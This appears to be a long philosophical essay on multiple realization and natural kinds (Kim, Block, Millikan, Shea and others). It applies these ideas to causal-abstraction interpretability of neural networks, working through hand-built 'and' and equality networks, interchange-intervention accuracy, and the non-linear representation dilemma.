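The right-hand column never passes 3/4, however much jadeite the collector buys. Evidence raises credence in the hypothesis that makes it more probable, but n green jadeites have the same probability, 1/(n+1), under both hypotheses. The credences therefore stay at 1/2 each. As the collector buys more jadeite, they become surer about jadeite but no surer about whether nephrite is like it.

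The collector can quickly test whether jadeite and nephrite share a frequency of green by sampling nephrite. Suppose the collector finds one green nephrite after 1,000 green jadeites. The shared hypothesis gave that a probability of 0.999 and the independent one gave it 0.5, so credence in a shared frequency rises from 1/2 to about 2/3, and the probability that the next nephrite is green is 0.89. After five green nephrites, that probability is 0.98. If the first nephrite is not green, credence in a shared frequency falls to about 0.2%.

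The ceiling depends on the starting credence. If the collector gives credence p to a shared frequency, the ceiling is (1+p)/2. It is 1/2 for someone who agrees with Kim and sets p at zero, and there is no ceiling for someone certain that the minerals are alike. Green jadeites leave p unchanged only because both hypotheses make the same predictions about jadeite. If the collector thought that a shared cause would make at least half of all jade green, green jadeites would slightly favor the shared hypothesis, and the ceiling would rise to 5/6.

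The same arithmetic applies to the invented adding network with its groups A and B. A researcher who starts with even credences and sees a thousand successful swaps from A should still put the chance of success with B below 3/4. One successful swap from B would then raise that figure more than any number of further swaps from A. Sampling the carrying pairs at random protects well against missing B here, because A handles 25 of the 45 pairs and ten random pairs would all come from A only about three times in a thousand. Random sampling protects much less well if the second route handles one input in ten thousand.

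A researcher who didn't know about A and B would apply (n+1)/(n+2) to the next carry. This needn't be irrational, for the same reason Block gives about people who don't know that pain and N go together. But the researcher would be too confident, and could correct this only by learning that the realizers differ. The prediction should depend on p, and the value chosen for p needs some justification.

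### The Disney Principle

According to Block's Disney Principle, the laws of nature limit the ways to make a thing that fits a given description. The name comes from Walt Disney's films, in which teacups think and talk, though real teacups don't have the structure for it. The limits are loose for simple things such as an "and" gate, which could be made of electronic parts or of cats, mice and cheese, but they may be tight for thinking. Block suggests that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could think, though he admits this is a wild guess. His argument needs only that there are some limits on what can think. If there are, everything that thinks is alike in meeting them, and possible thinkers have more in common than Kim and Fodor supposed.

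Selection, learning and design also tend to make realizers alike. Eyes have evolved more than once, each generation of schoolchildren comes to understand fractions through different lessons, and pens differ in material and mechanism but none dissolves in ink. Block thinks these forces alone would produce only shallow similarities, because natural selection favors organs that do their job regardless of how they do it, and he says there are no deep scientific laws of pens. But the forces can produce only what the Disney Principle allows. An eye has to bring light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information in it, and only some materials are transparent enough. So we should expect unrelated eyes to be alike in design and, to a lesser extent, in material.

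Block is wary of inferring that other evolved creatures share a trait because it is useful to us. For example, distraction by pain may help us deal with its cause, but this doesn't show that pain would distract every evolved creature. Someone with a sprained ankle who is being chased by a bear would do better to ignore the ankle. Explanations based on usefulness are easy to make up, and many traits are only by-products of traits that selection favored. The Disney Principle avoids this problem. If there are few ways to build an eye, the features that come with those ways will recur whether or not they are useful. Block concedes that nobody knows how strong the constraints are, and so nobody knows how far wrong Kim is.

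Block doesn't apply his argument to variables inside a neural network, but it extends to them fairly directly. Training corresponds to selection, and the architecture sets the channels, since a layer can only add up weighted numbers and apply its fixed function. Training will push two routes to the carry toward the same right answers, but whether they are alike in any other way depends on how many ways those operations can compute a carry. There may be a great many in a large network, so the Disney Principle alone is not a strong reason to set p high.

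### Design properties and realization properties

Block then divides the features that a science might want to project into two kinds. Design properties ("D properties") come from selection, learning or design working within nature's limits. Realization properties are peculiarities of the material that happens to realize a function.

His best example of a design property comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. When an animal learns something about one stimulus, the probability that it will treat another the same way falls exponentially with the distance between them in an abstract psychological space. Shepard found this curve in pigeons' perception of color and people's perception of Morse code, among other cases. He also showed that a good engineer would build it into a creature, given a few simple assumptions about the creature's needs and surroundings. We would therefore expect it in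 the next evolved animal we study, and even in an artificial one.

As an example of a realization property, Block describes pilots in the Second World War who felt pain in their teeth when they flew in unpressurized planes. U.S. Air Force dentists traced the pain to earlier dental work done without a local anesthetic. Air in the pilots' sinuses expanded at altitude, and the stimulation brought back the old pain. Evolution is very unlikely to have selected for this effect, and a creature whose pain has a different physical basis probably wouldn't share it.

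In a network, the nearest equivalent of a design property is giving the right answer on ordinary inputs, because training rewards it directly. Which units are active and how a pattern affects unrelated outputs are more like realization properties. The result of an interchange intervention falls between the two. Training never rewards a network for producing the appropriate output after a swap, so correct answers from both A and B are only a weak reason to expect that patterns from both will pass an interchange test.

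Godman (2015), in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It*, accepts that selection can give unlike mechanisms the same effect but doubts that this makes them a kind. If we group organs together because evolution selected them for detecting light, we learn little from the discovery that they all detect light. Godman cites John Stuart Mill, who said that horses form a kind because they share a great many features beyond those by which we recognize them. White horses don't form a kind of their own, because they share only their whiteness beyond what all horses share. Shepard's curve partly answers this objection, since the definition of perception doesn't mention it. But Block himself says that the curve, unlike most of experimental psychology, could be discovered largely by thought. The only generalization that holds for all realizers of the carry might be their effect on the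 tens digit, in which case "carry = 1" would be more like "white horse" than "horse".

### Kinds that are relative and come in degrees

Block concludes that kinds are relative to the sort of feature we want to project, and that they come in degrees because they rest on similarity, which also comes in degrees. It is therefore a mistake to ask whether a property is a kind and expect a yes or a no. Perception, for example, is a good kind for predicting how a creature will generalize from one stimulus to another, but a poor one for predicting whether people who have lost a hand will feel it when someone touches their cheek. Some do, because the brain areas that serve the hand and the cheek are next to each other.

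Even jade is a kind to some small degree. Jadeite and nephrite look alike, there can be only so many ways to make something with that appearance, and Block thinks any real resemblance makes another slightly more likely. In the collector's terms, p is above zero. Block admits that "real resemblance" is hard to define, since any two things share the property of being one or the other of them, and that we may not be able to explain it without already using projectibility. His account therefore still faces Goodman's problem.

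This gives Block an answer to Kim's dilemma. Pain and the list of its possible realizers are both kinds for some purposes and less so for others. If reduction requires kinds in an absolute sense, there is no fact of the matter about whether pain reduces to physics. Block also agrees with Fodor only in part. Perception can be a scientific kind with many realizations even if there is no science of all possible perception, and Block sees no reason to believe there is one.

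Realizers of a network variable can differ in shape (where they lie in activation space), in origin (what computation produced them) and in effect (what later layers do with them). The same set of realizers may support good predictions about effect but none about origin.

Block has a doubt about his own conclusion. Kim treated projectible kinds and kinds with causal powers as the same, but Block asks how causal efficacy could come in degrees. Pen makers have combined a cylindrical shape with a pointed end that lets out fluid, so we can project well from one pen to the next, but it doesn't follow that being a pen causes anything. He suggests we may have to separate projectible kinds from causally efficacious ones.

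IIA measures how well a group of activation patterns matches its label, which is slightly different from measuring degrees of causal efficacy. An IIA of 94% means that the swapped patterns had the effects the algorithm predicts 94% of the time. This match can be a matter of degree, as Block's graded notion of a kind would lead us to expect, without any single pattern having its causal powers only partly.

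### What holds a kind together?

Block leaves open what makes the members of a kind alike. Four philosophers have given answers, but none discusses the internal variables of a trained network, so applying their answers to the carry requires inference.

Richard Boyd thinks of a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, either because some of them make the others more likely or because an underlying mechanism maintains them all. He calls this homeostasis, and his standard example is a biological species. A member may lack some of the properties, as Manx cats lack tails. Boyd brings in causes because he thinks induction succeeds only when we fit our categories to "the causal structure of the world" (quoted in Khalidi 2023, *Cognitive Kinds*). By this standard the patterns in group A have a good claim to be a kind, because one set of weights produces them all and would give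 them other features in common. A's patterns and B's have no comparable mechanism in common. Training is at most a weak candidate, because it maintained only one shared feature, agreement with the correct answers, and it stopped when the weights became fixed.

Khalidi considers Boyd's requirement too strict. He argues that in many cases no mechanism holds the properties together, and they may recur through independent causes without being in equilibrium. He proposes that kinds are "nodes in causal networks", meaning properties, or groups of properties, with systematic causal connections to others. These properties may be functional or relational, and they needn't concern a thing's microscopic structure. He prefers "real kinds" to "natural kinds", partly because artificial things, including artificially intelligent systems, can belong to kinds that are just as objective.

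The carry has a stronger case for being a natural kind on this account. If the later layers use only the total activity of A and B, then "A or B is active" has a systematic effect of its own, and the different origins of the two groups don't count against it. Otherwise A and B look like two nodes that happen to lead to the same answer. Any variable in an algorithm is also a node in a causal model, but only because whoever wrote the algorithm put it there. Khalidi's nodes are in the world, and we judge whether our categories match them by how well those categories help us to generalize, explain and predict.

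Weiskopf's *The functional unity of special science kinds* uses a different test. Its main example is lateral inhibition, in which active cells in the eye dampen their neighbors and so sharpen edges. Horseshoe crabs do this with a near-random tangle of fibers, and mammals do it with neatly layered tissue that has different cells and different chemical signals. Engineers have also built it into silicon chips. Both animals see Mach bands, illusory stripes at the ends of a brightness gradient, and the standard explanation is that lateral inhibition causes them. If so, different mechanisms share an effect that isn't part of what it means to be an eye, which Kim's argument seems to rule out. Weiskopf notes that the explanation is disputed, but the crabs and the mammals would share lateral inhibition even if that explanation is wrong.

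He counts short-term memory stores, in brains and in computers, as a kind because we repeatedly need them as parts of well-supported models of how creatures do things, not because of such shared effects. He doubts that many generalizations are true of all of them. His account also allows for degrees, since a part can matter more or less in a model, and a model can apply more or less widely. Godman objects that whatever such a model implies about its parts follows from the model, so it gives us no reason to expect undiscovered similarities among them.

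If Weiskopf is right, this is no objection to his kinds, but it means he and Kim are answering different questions. The kind "memory store" can be indispensable to our explanations even if we can infer little about one memory store from evidence about another.

Weiskopf says that if our best models of cognition use artificial neural networks, the networks' units and weights are psychological kinds. To extend this to a variable inside one network, we would ask how often the network reuses it. A carry variable used in addition, multiplication and date arithmetic would be a better candidate for a kind than one used only in addition, even if its realizers were less alike.

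Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, denies that there can be one empirical science of everything that fits a functional definition. If having a mind means fitting a certain pattern of causes and effects, then humans, Martians and robots with minds all fit that pattern simply because we count only things that fit it as having minds. We can't infer anything further about one of them from studying another. She grants that selection can explain how different mechanisms came to share a function, but argues that this gives no reason to expect them to share anything else. For example, fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with very similar motions but have very different bones and muscles.

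She distinguishes two ways in which members of a genuine kind can be alike for a reason. Members of "eternal" kinds share the same nature, so one pure sample of diethyl ether is enough to establish its boiling point. Members of historical kinds are alike because they were copied from one another or from a common model, or because the same continuing environment shaped them. Species are historical kinds, and so is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. All Valiants were built from one plan with the same machines, which is why the fenders of any Valiant kept outdoors tended to rust. Copying is imperfect, so generalizations about historical kinds have exceptions. Jade has neither sort of unity, since its two minerals have their properties for separate reasons.

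The activation patterns of a trained network seem closest to the Valiants. They don't copy one another, but the same weights produce them on every run, so patterns that come from the same weights by the same route are alike for a reason. A and B are a harder case. One training process shaped them both, and Millikan counts a shared environment as a historical link. But if training built the two routes separately and rewarded only their answers, they resemble each other in the same way as the fish and the otter.

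Millikan also warns against seeing multiple realization everywhere. She asks whether the liver's function is multiply realized because some people's livers have more cells, and suggests that the interesting cases are those in which mechanisms work on different principles, rather than being different embodiments of one principle. The two natural realizers of V₁ in the "and" network are different embodiments of one principle, because the same weighted sum gives y₁ = 1 at both. Millikan's example of different principles is mental arithmetic, where people multiply in different ways depending on which number facts they remember easily and which strategies come naturally to them. A network that learned from many sums may also have picked up several methods, and which one it uses may depend on the digits.

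## If a network exactly implements an algorithm, are the algorithm's variables kinds?

In the invented adding network, the answer depended on whether the later layers combine groups A and B or handle them separately. We can settle that only by examining the weights, which are hard to interpret in a trained network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it implements a known algorithm exactly. One value of one variable in that algorithm has two realizers that look quite different, so the network is a good test of how much exact implementation contributes to making a variable a kind.

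### A network that compares two pairs

The task is to decide whether the same relation holds within each of two pairs of objects. Two circles followed by two squares are "alike", because the objects match in each pair. A circle and a square followed by a star and a triangle are also "alike", because the objects differ in each pair. Two circles followed by a star and a triangle are "not alike". Psychologists have used versions of this task to test abstract thought in infants and animals. Chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not succeeded.

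The obvious algorithm has three variables besides its inputs. B₁ records whether the first pair is "same" or "different", B₂ records this for the second pair, and C is "alike" when B₁ and B₂ have the same value. In the network each object is a single number, 0 or 1, so there are sixteen possible inputs (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄). The first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

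h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Write s for h₁ + h₂ and t for h₃ + h₄. The second hidden layer also has four units, which hold max(0, s − t), max(0, t − s), s and t. The first two of these always add up to the distance between s and t. The output unit adds them and subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two:

y = max(0, |s − t| − 0.99(s + t))

An output of zero counts as "alike" and anything above zero counts as "not alike".

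At least one copy of the paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, but they have to be negative. With a plus sign, y = 0 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 when both pairs are unequal, which counts as "not alike", so four of the sixteen answers would be wrong. With a minus sign, the sum is −1.98 and the output is correctly zero. The formula for a larger version of the network in Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* also multiplies each difference by a number slightly below 1 and subtracts the result.

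When the first two objects are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both zero, so (0, 0) is the only natural realizer of "same". When the objects differ by an amount d, the pattern is (d, 0) if the first is larger and (0, d) if the second is larger. The realizers of "different" therefore lie on two perpendicular rays from the origin. If the inputs are only 0 and 1, d is always 1, and each ray contributes one point.

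The algorithm describes this network exactly. The output depends only on s and t, each of which is 0 or 1, and the four combinations give outputs of 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0. If we swap the patterns for B₁ between every ordered pair of base and source inputs, all 256 swaps match the algorithm. Unlike in the "and" network, the swaps don't create unnatural patterns, because the two pairs of objects vary independently and any pattern for the first pair occurs naturally beside any pattern for the second.

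### Unlike in shape, in origin or in effect

In this network, whether the two realizers of "different" are heterogeneous depends on whether we compare their shapes, origins or effects. Neither Kim nor his critics distinguish these three senses of heterogeneity.

The two realizers of "different" are clearly unlike geometrically. The point (1, 0) is 1 unit away from (0, 0), which realizes "same", but about 1.41 units away from (0, 1), the other realizer of "different". Sorting by distance alone would therefore not put the two "different" patterns together and leave the "same" pattern out.

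They also differ somewhat in origin. One unit subtracts the second object from the first, and the other does the reverse. If we increase x₁ a little, a pattern on the first ray grows and a pattern on the second ray shrinks. A researcher who had studied only pairs with a larger first object might conclude that raising x₁ always raises s, which is false for the other ray. Still, both units subtract and then discard negative results, and Millikan would probably call them two embodiments of one principle.

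The realizers have the same effects. The weights out of h₁ are identical to the weights out of h₂, so (d, 0) and (0, d) contribute the same numbers to every unit in the next layer. Which ray the pattern was on therefore can't be recovered from that layer's sums.

Activations that are alike in shape or origin can also differ in their effects. If the inputs could be larger numbers, (1, 0) and (200, 0) would lie on the same ray and come from the same unit by the same subtraction, but they would send different totals to the next layer.

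Kim's argument that pain is not a scientific kind requires its realizers to differ in their effects. He says that calling them heterogeneous must mean that they are "heterogeneous as causal powers". *Emergence Unscathed*, a reply to Kim, quotes the step where he assumes "ex hypothesi" that the realizers are distinct causal kinds. That assumption may be reasonable for humans and Martians. In a network we can check it against the weights, and it is false for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

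Differences in shape matter to Kim only as evidence. He thinks it is relevant that jadeite and nephrite are different chemical kinds because a mineral's microstructure determines many of its other properties. Someone who can't calculate a mineral's color from its structure therefore has reason to treat a difference in structure as a warning that other properties may differ too. Anyone who has the equality network's weights can work out the effects, so they don't need the warning.

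Kim's jade example is more general than his argument about causal powers. It shows only that samples of one thing may tell us nothing about another, which can also happen when the two differ in origin. The mistaken generalization about raising x₁ fails in this way. So "different" is a good kind for predicting what the network will do next and a poorer one for predicting how a change in the input will affect it. This fits Block's view that kinds are relative to what we want to project.

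### What exactness guarantees

The agreement about effects is not peculiar to this network. It follows from the definition of constructive abstraction. Suppose two interventions, i and j, put the units for a variable X into two different realizers of the same value x and are otherwise alike. Both have the same counterpart in the algorithm, "set X to x", so ω(i) = ω(j), and

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) = Run(H_ω(j)) = τ(Run(Lⱼ)).

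Each variable in the algorithm ends up with the same value whichever realizer we choose. A researcher who knows that an abstraction is exact therefore need not worry that one covered realizer will behave differently from the others, as nephrite might from jadeite, at least in its effects on the algorithm's own variables.

This guarantee is more informative than the fact that all sleeping drugs cause sleep, which is true by definition. The pattern (0, 1) is labeled "different" because unequal objects produced it, whatever the later layers do with it. The label doesn't imply that all patterns labeled this way lead to the same answer, and with different weights they would not.

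The guarantee covers only the algorithm's variables and the interventions that have a counterpart in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues explain that constructive abstraction includes every interchange intervention but is constrained by what actually happens in the model on its input space. Their value map for B₁ assigns "same" if h₁ equals h₂. This gives the right label to all three natural patterns. But it also assigns "same" to (3, 3), which has a sum of 6 and which no input produces, because one of the two units is always zero. With an equal second pair, the output is 6 − 0.99 × 6 = 0.06, so the network outputs "not alike" where the algorithm outputs "alike". To keep the abstraction exact, we have to leave the value map undefined for (3, 3).

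We could instead count a pattern as "same" when h₁ + h₂ is zero. This map agrees with the first on every natural pattern but disagrees on (3, 3), so the two are related as "green" and "grue" are. Interchange interventions between whole patterns can never distinguish the two maps, but we can distinguish them from the weights, because the next layer depends on the sum of the two units and not on whether they are equal.

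The larger version of the network has three shapes, a triangle, a square and a pentagon, each represented by a pair of random numbers. Four objects give 81 possible inputs. Geiger and colleagues cover 6,561 swaps from a single source and 531,441 from two sources at once, and they provide code that checks that the network and the algorithm agree. This is a complete proof for those shapes, but it works by checking every case, like Kim's example of the coins in a pocket. Exact agreement over a finite set of inputs is compatible with the set being a kind, but by itself it doesn't tell us what to expect from a fourth shape.

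### Larger differences

Three of the equality network's four laws hold for inputs of any size, not just 0 and 1. Two equal pairs always give zero. An equal pair and an unequal pair, in either order, give 0.01 times the difference between the unequal numbers, which is always above zero.

The fourth law, that "different" and "different" give "alike", has exceptions. Suppose s is larger than t and both are above zero. The network answers "not alike" when

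s − t > 0.99(s + t),

which simplifies to 0.01s > 1.99t, or s > 199t. By symmetry it also makes this mistake when t is more than 199 times s. If the first pair differs by 200 and the second by 1, the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, so the network answers "not alike" although both pairs are unequal. If the first pair differs by 199, the output is 198 − 0.99 × 200 = 0, and the answer is right.

If we replace the weight 0.99 with any number c between 0 and 1, the network still makes mistakes, starting at a ratio of (1 + c)/(1 − c). Setting c to 0.999 raises this limit from 199 to 1,999. Setting c to 1 removes the limit, but then the output is zero for every input, so the network can no longer recognize pairs that are not alike.

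No network of this general sort can implement the algorithm on all real numbers, because its output changes continuously with its input while the correct answer jumps. Suppose "alike" means an output of zero or less. Let the first pair differ by 1 and the second by an amount that shrinks to zero. The correct answer is "alike" until the second difference reaches zero, when it becomes "not alike". But if the output is zero or less for every nonzero difference, continuity makes it zero or less at zero too, so the network gets that case wrong. Suppose instead that "alike" means an output above zero. The output must then be above zero for four equal objects. By continuity, it is also above zero when one object differs very slightly from the rest, although the correct answer is then "not alike".

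These exceptions are consistent with Fodor's view, because he expected the laws of special sciences to have exceptions that a lower-level science explains, and the weights explain these completely. The example also supports Davidson's point that projectibility belongs to hypotheses. The same observations on small inputs, and the same realizer set, support one generalization about "different" that extends to every real number and another that fails at a ratio of 199. We could not have determined from the sixteen binary inputs which generalization would extend.

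### The same answers from different weights

The first and second rays have the same effects only because the weights leaving h₁ and h₂ are equal. Suppose we multiply the weights leaving h₂ by 0.5 and change nothing else. The next layer now depends on h₁ + 0.5h₂, so an unequal first pair contributes 1 if its first object is larger and only 0.5 if its second is. A more drastic change is to multiply the same weights by 0, so that h₂ has no influence at all. The outputs of the three networks are:

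| First pair | Second pair | Correct answer | Original | h₂ halved | h₂ removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | alike | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| equal | unequal | not alike | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) | equal | not alike | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) | unequal | alike | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | equal | not alike | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | unequal | alike | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The halved network answers all sixteen inputs correctly, and all 256 swaps of B₁ still match the algorithm. The abstraction is as exact as before, although the two realizers of "different" no longer have the same effects. One of the units that the algorithm leaves out now holds 1 for the first realizer and 0.5 for the second. When the second pair is equal, the output is 0.01 for the first realizer and 0.005 for the second. The value map for C does not register this difference in output because it counts everything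 above zero as "not alike". If an engineer later connected the output to a component that responds only above 0.007, the component would work for only half of the unequal first pairs.

The halved weights also change how the network handles larger numbers. When the first pair is (1, 0) and the second pair differs by 100, the network correctly answers "alike", because 99 − 0.99 × 101 is below zero. When the first pair is (0, 1) instead, the output is 99.5 − 0.99 × 100.5 = 0.005, so the network wrongly answers "not alike". A researcher who had tested only the first realizer would have made the wrong prediction about the second, even though both had passed every swap on binary inputs.

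Further training could cause this sort of drift. In ordinary gradient descent, the change to a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit that feeds it. If someone trained the original network further on examples in which the first object of the first pair was never the smaller, h₂ would always be zero, so its outgoing weights would not change while those of h₁ did. Geiger and colleagues list further learning among the things that implementation, as they define it, doesn't let us predict.

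Still, the halved network gives Kim only a weak case. The next layer depends on a single quantity, h₁ + 0.5h₂, which is above zero for exactly the natural patterns that count as "different". The two realizers give this quantity different values, much as (1, 0) and (2, 0) differ in the original network. On Kim's own principle, things belong to one kind insofar as they have *similar* causal powers, but he doesn't say how similar they must be. It seems reasonable to keep "different" as one kind here, while noting that its two realizers differ in strength.

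If we remove h₂ altogether, the network gives the wrong answer on the four inputs, out of sixteen, whose first pair is (0, 1). When we test swaps of B₁ across all the inputs, the 64 swaps that take their pattern from a (0, 1) pair fail, and the IIA is 75%. But if we test only the other twelve inputs, every answer is correct and all 144 swaps match. We are then in the same position as Kim's collector, because every sample of "different" came from one ray.

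One could say that the altered network computes equality with a mistake about (0, 1), or that it computes something else perfectly. If B₁ is replaced by a variable that records whether the first object is larger than the second, the resulting algorithm agrees with the network on all sixteen inputs and all 256 swaps. In discussing a similar choice, Geiger and colleagues hold that the network strictly implements the algorithm that fits perfectly, but suggest that the imperfect one may sometimes explain more, perhaps because it is simpler or because some larger system treats the deviation as an error and corrects it. Neither reason does much to support the imperfect algorithm here, since "Is the first larger?" is no more complicated than "Are they equal?" and there is no larger system. The weights support the second description, on which (0, 0) and (0, 1) realize one value and (1, 0) realizes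 the other.

### Can a set of points be a vehicle?

In all three networks the same inputs produce the same three patterns, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only the later weights differ, and they determine which patterns belong together. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has a view of mental representation on which something like this should be expected. Philosophers call the state or structure that carries a content its vehicle, as ink marks are the vehicle of a written word. According to Geiger and colleagues, Shea proposed in 2007 that the vehicles in a neural network are neither single units nor groups of units but something like sets of points in a group's state space. (State space is another name for activation space.)

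*The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* quotes Shea's reason for treating such states as different realizations of one vehicle, which is that they are "importantly alike for internal processing." This test concerns the states' effects, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the original equality network easily pass it. The paper also argues that if several states explain something through their number or total, then what matters is a property they share, which "screens off" whatever distinguishes them, so they are realizers of one vehicle. The next layer of the equality network adds h₁ and h₂ and depends only on the total, so by this argument the two rays belong to one vehicle too.

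Shea's own candidates are clusters, sets of points close to one another. Points that are close together in one layer give the next step of the computation nearly the same input, whatever the weights, so the network will usually treat a new input that lands in a familiar cluster like the inputs already there. This explains how a network can be right about inputs outside its training set. But the realizers of "different" do not form a cluster, since (0, 0) lies between the two rays and is closer to each point than the points are to each other. They come together only in the next layer, where both give s = 1.

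A cluster is therefore a safer basis for prediction than a set whose members are grouped because later layers use them in the same way. We can predict without looking at the weights that (1.02, 0) will have nearly the same effect on the next layer as (1, 0). We have to look at the weights, or test both rays, to know that (0, 1) has the same effect as (1, 0). But even a small difference between points can change the answer. When the second pair is equal, (0, 0) gives "alike" and (0.001, 0) gives "not alike".

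Some variables that satisfy the definition of implementation have no such set of points. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the same task in which one component, D₁, records whether the first pair matches, and another, D₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs. The output copies D₂. Nothing depends on D₁, so overwriting it leaves the answer unchanged. A translation can still turn this circuit into the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. To set B₁ to "different", one has to set D₁ and also replace the function that computes D₂ with one that gives the opposite of B₂. The vehicle of B₁, if there is one, is this operation rather than a set of states. Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, but grant that we might not want to explain its success by saying that it represents, for example, whether the second pair is the same. The circuit's states fail Shea's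 test because no component separately records whether the second pair matches, and D₁, which records whether the first does, plays no part in computing the answer.

How much of this depends on the network, and how much on the interests of whoever describes it? In a 2025 book, the philosopher Frances Egan holds that vehicles are real but that the contents we assign to them depend on our purposes. Mace and Roskies discuss the book in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, and their title suggests that the two positions are "uneasy bedfellows". Egan's division seems natural enough for the network without h₂. The weights group (0, 1) with (0, 0) whatever we call the group, and we can describe it as either "same, with one mistake" or "not larger".

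Whether later use is enough to unify a set of points depends on how much of that use has to agree. If only the final answers must agree, the halved network passes, but we learn nothing from this about how strong its output is or what it will do with larger numbers. A stricter requirement is that the next layer receive the same total from every realizer. The original network meets this requirement on binary inputs, so everything later, including units the algorithm doesn't mention, must respond to both realizers in the same way. This is the similarity in causal powers that Kim asked for. It would also survive adding new layers on top, since they could depend only on what the existing layers pass on.

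## Can an arbitrary grouping of activations pass the same tests?

The rotation that separates the two inputs of the "and" network is about as simple as an alignment map can be, since one angle fixes it. But the general definition of implementation requires only that the map be reversible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any reversible map, then under five assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. In that case, a perfect IIA doesn't show that the realizers of a value have anything in common.

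### The five assumptions

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could in principle number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and digital images, but not of inputs that can be any real number.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activation pattern in any layer.
3. Every answer stays within reach from every layer. For each answer, some activation pattern makes the network give it outright, without a tie.
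4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption, which sounds the most demanding, holds with probability 1 for transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) when their weights are random and exact. The third can fail in a language model whose vocabulary is so large that some words can never be the model's top prediction, although this seems to be rare in practice.

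The theorem covers the weaker, input-restricted relation that most experiments test.

### A lookup table for the "and" network

The proof constructs a map that amounts to a lookup table. The "and" network is small enough to do this by hand.

One algorithm that the network doesn't appear to use has a single internal variable, P, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true. The algorithm outputs "true" when the first input is true and P is false, which gives the right answer for all four input combinations.

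First, we number each natural activation pattern by its input: 10 for (0, 0), 20 for (0, 1), 30 for (1, 0) and 40 for (1, 1). The alignment map sends each pattern to a point with its number in both coordinates, so the pattern for (1, 0) goes to (30, 30). The first coordinate belongs to P and the second is spare. Since either coordinate identifies the input, the value map for P can count 20 and 30 as true and 10 and 40 as false. These truth values come entirely from running the algorithm on the four inputs and recording the results.

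Consider a swap with (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. It replaces the first coordinate of (30, 30) with 10, which gives (10, 30). No input produces this pair, so we may still choose which activation pattern it converts back to. The algorithm outputs "true" because the base's first input is true and the source's P is false, so we convert (10, 30) to any unused pattern for which the network also outputs "true", such as h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, where the output is 0.2.

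Swaps can create twelve mixed pairs of this kind. The correct answer is "true" for three of them, and we can send those to (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) in the plane of h₁ and h₂. It is "false" for the other nine, and we can send those to (−1, 0) through (−9, 0). All sixteen interchange interventions now match the algorithm, so the IIA is 100%.

The general proof follows the same steps. There are only countably many natural patterns but uncountably many real numbers, so every pattern can have its own number in every coordinate. After a swap, the variable's coordinate identifies the source and the spare coordinate identifies the base, and together they determine the algorithm's answer. The network's output changes continuously, so if one pattern gives an answer outright, all patterns close enough to it give the same answer. Each answer therefore has uncountably many patterns, and the map has used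 only countably many of them, so an unused one is always available. The proof repeats this layer by layer.

A linear map can't do the same for P. Take (1, 0) as the base again, where the network's output is −0.52. P is false for the sources (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a swap from either must raise the output by more than 0.52. With a linear map, the effect of swapping from (0, 1) is the sum of those two effects, so it raises the output by more than 1.04 and the network's answer is "true". The algorithm's answer is "false", because P is true for (0, 1).

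### What the realizer sets look like

In the lookup table, the realizer set of "P is true" contains the natural patterns for (0, 1) and (1, 0), plus six of the nine points from (−1, 0) to (−9, 0). The other three points belong to "P is false". The split of these nine points depends only on the order in which we filled in the table. A different order could have put (−1, 0) in the other set, and every swap would still have matched.

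This set is a gerrymandered disjunction. Its members need not be close together in activation space, and no computation in the network separates them from the members of the other set. Their effects agree only because we assigned each one to the set that made the answer come out right. The guarantee that follows from exact abstraction still holds, so it can hold for realizers that share nothing except the answers they lead to.

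The table also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Four inputs need twelve entries for mixed pairs, and a thousand would need 999,000. The entry for one pair can't be used to predict the next, so a researcher who has filled in the table for a thousand inputs can extend it to another input in many incompatible ways, just as Goodman's color words agree up to the year 2000 and differ afterward. The rotation for V₁ and V₂ needs one angle and no new entries when inputs are added.

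### Can researchers find such maps in practice?

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing power. The simplest picked out raw units, and the next was a rotation, as in the usual method. The most powerful was a reversible neural network, which can bend activation space as well as rotate it.

They first trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units on the same equality task that the hand-built network solved. Each of the four objects was a list of four random numbers, and the network learned to answer correctly more than 99% of the time. They then tested whether it implements the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results. With rotations, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the first two, which suggests that the network represents the two comparisons early and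 has merged them by the third layer. With the powerful maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so the difference that suggested merging disappeared.

Next they tried untrained networks with random weights. The most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80% on the same algorithm, where guessing would give about 50%. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps were enough to reach a high IIA.

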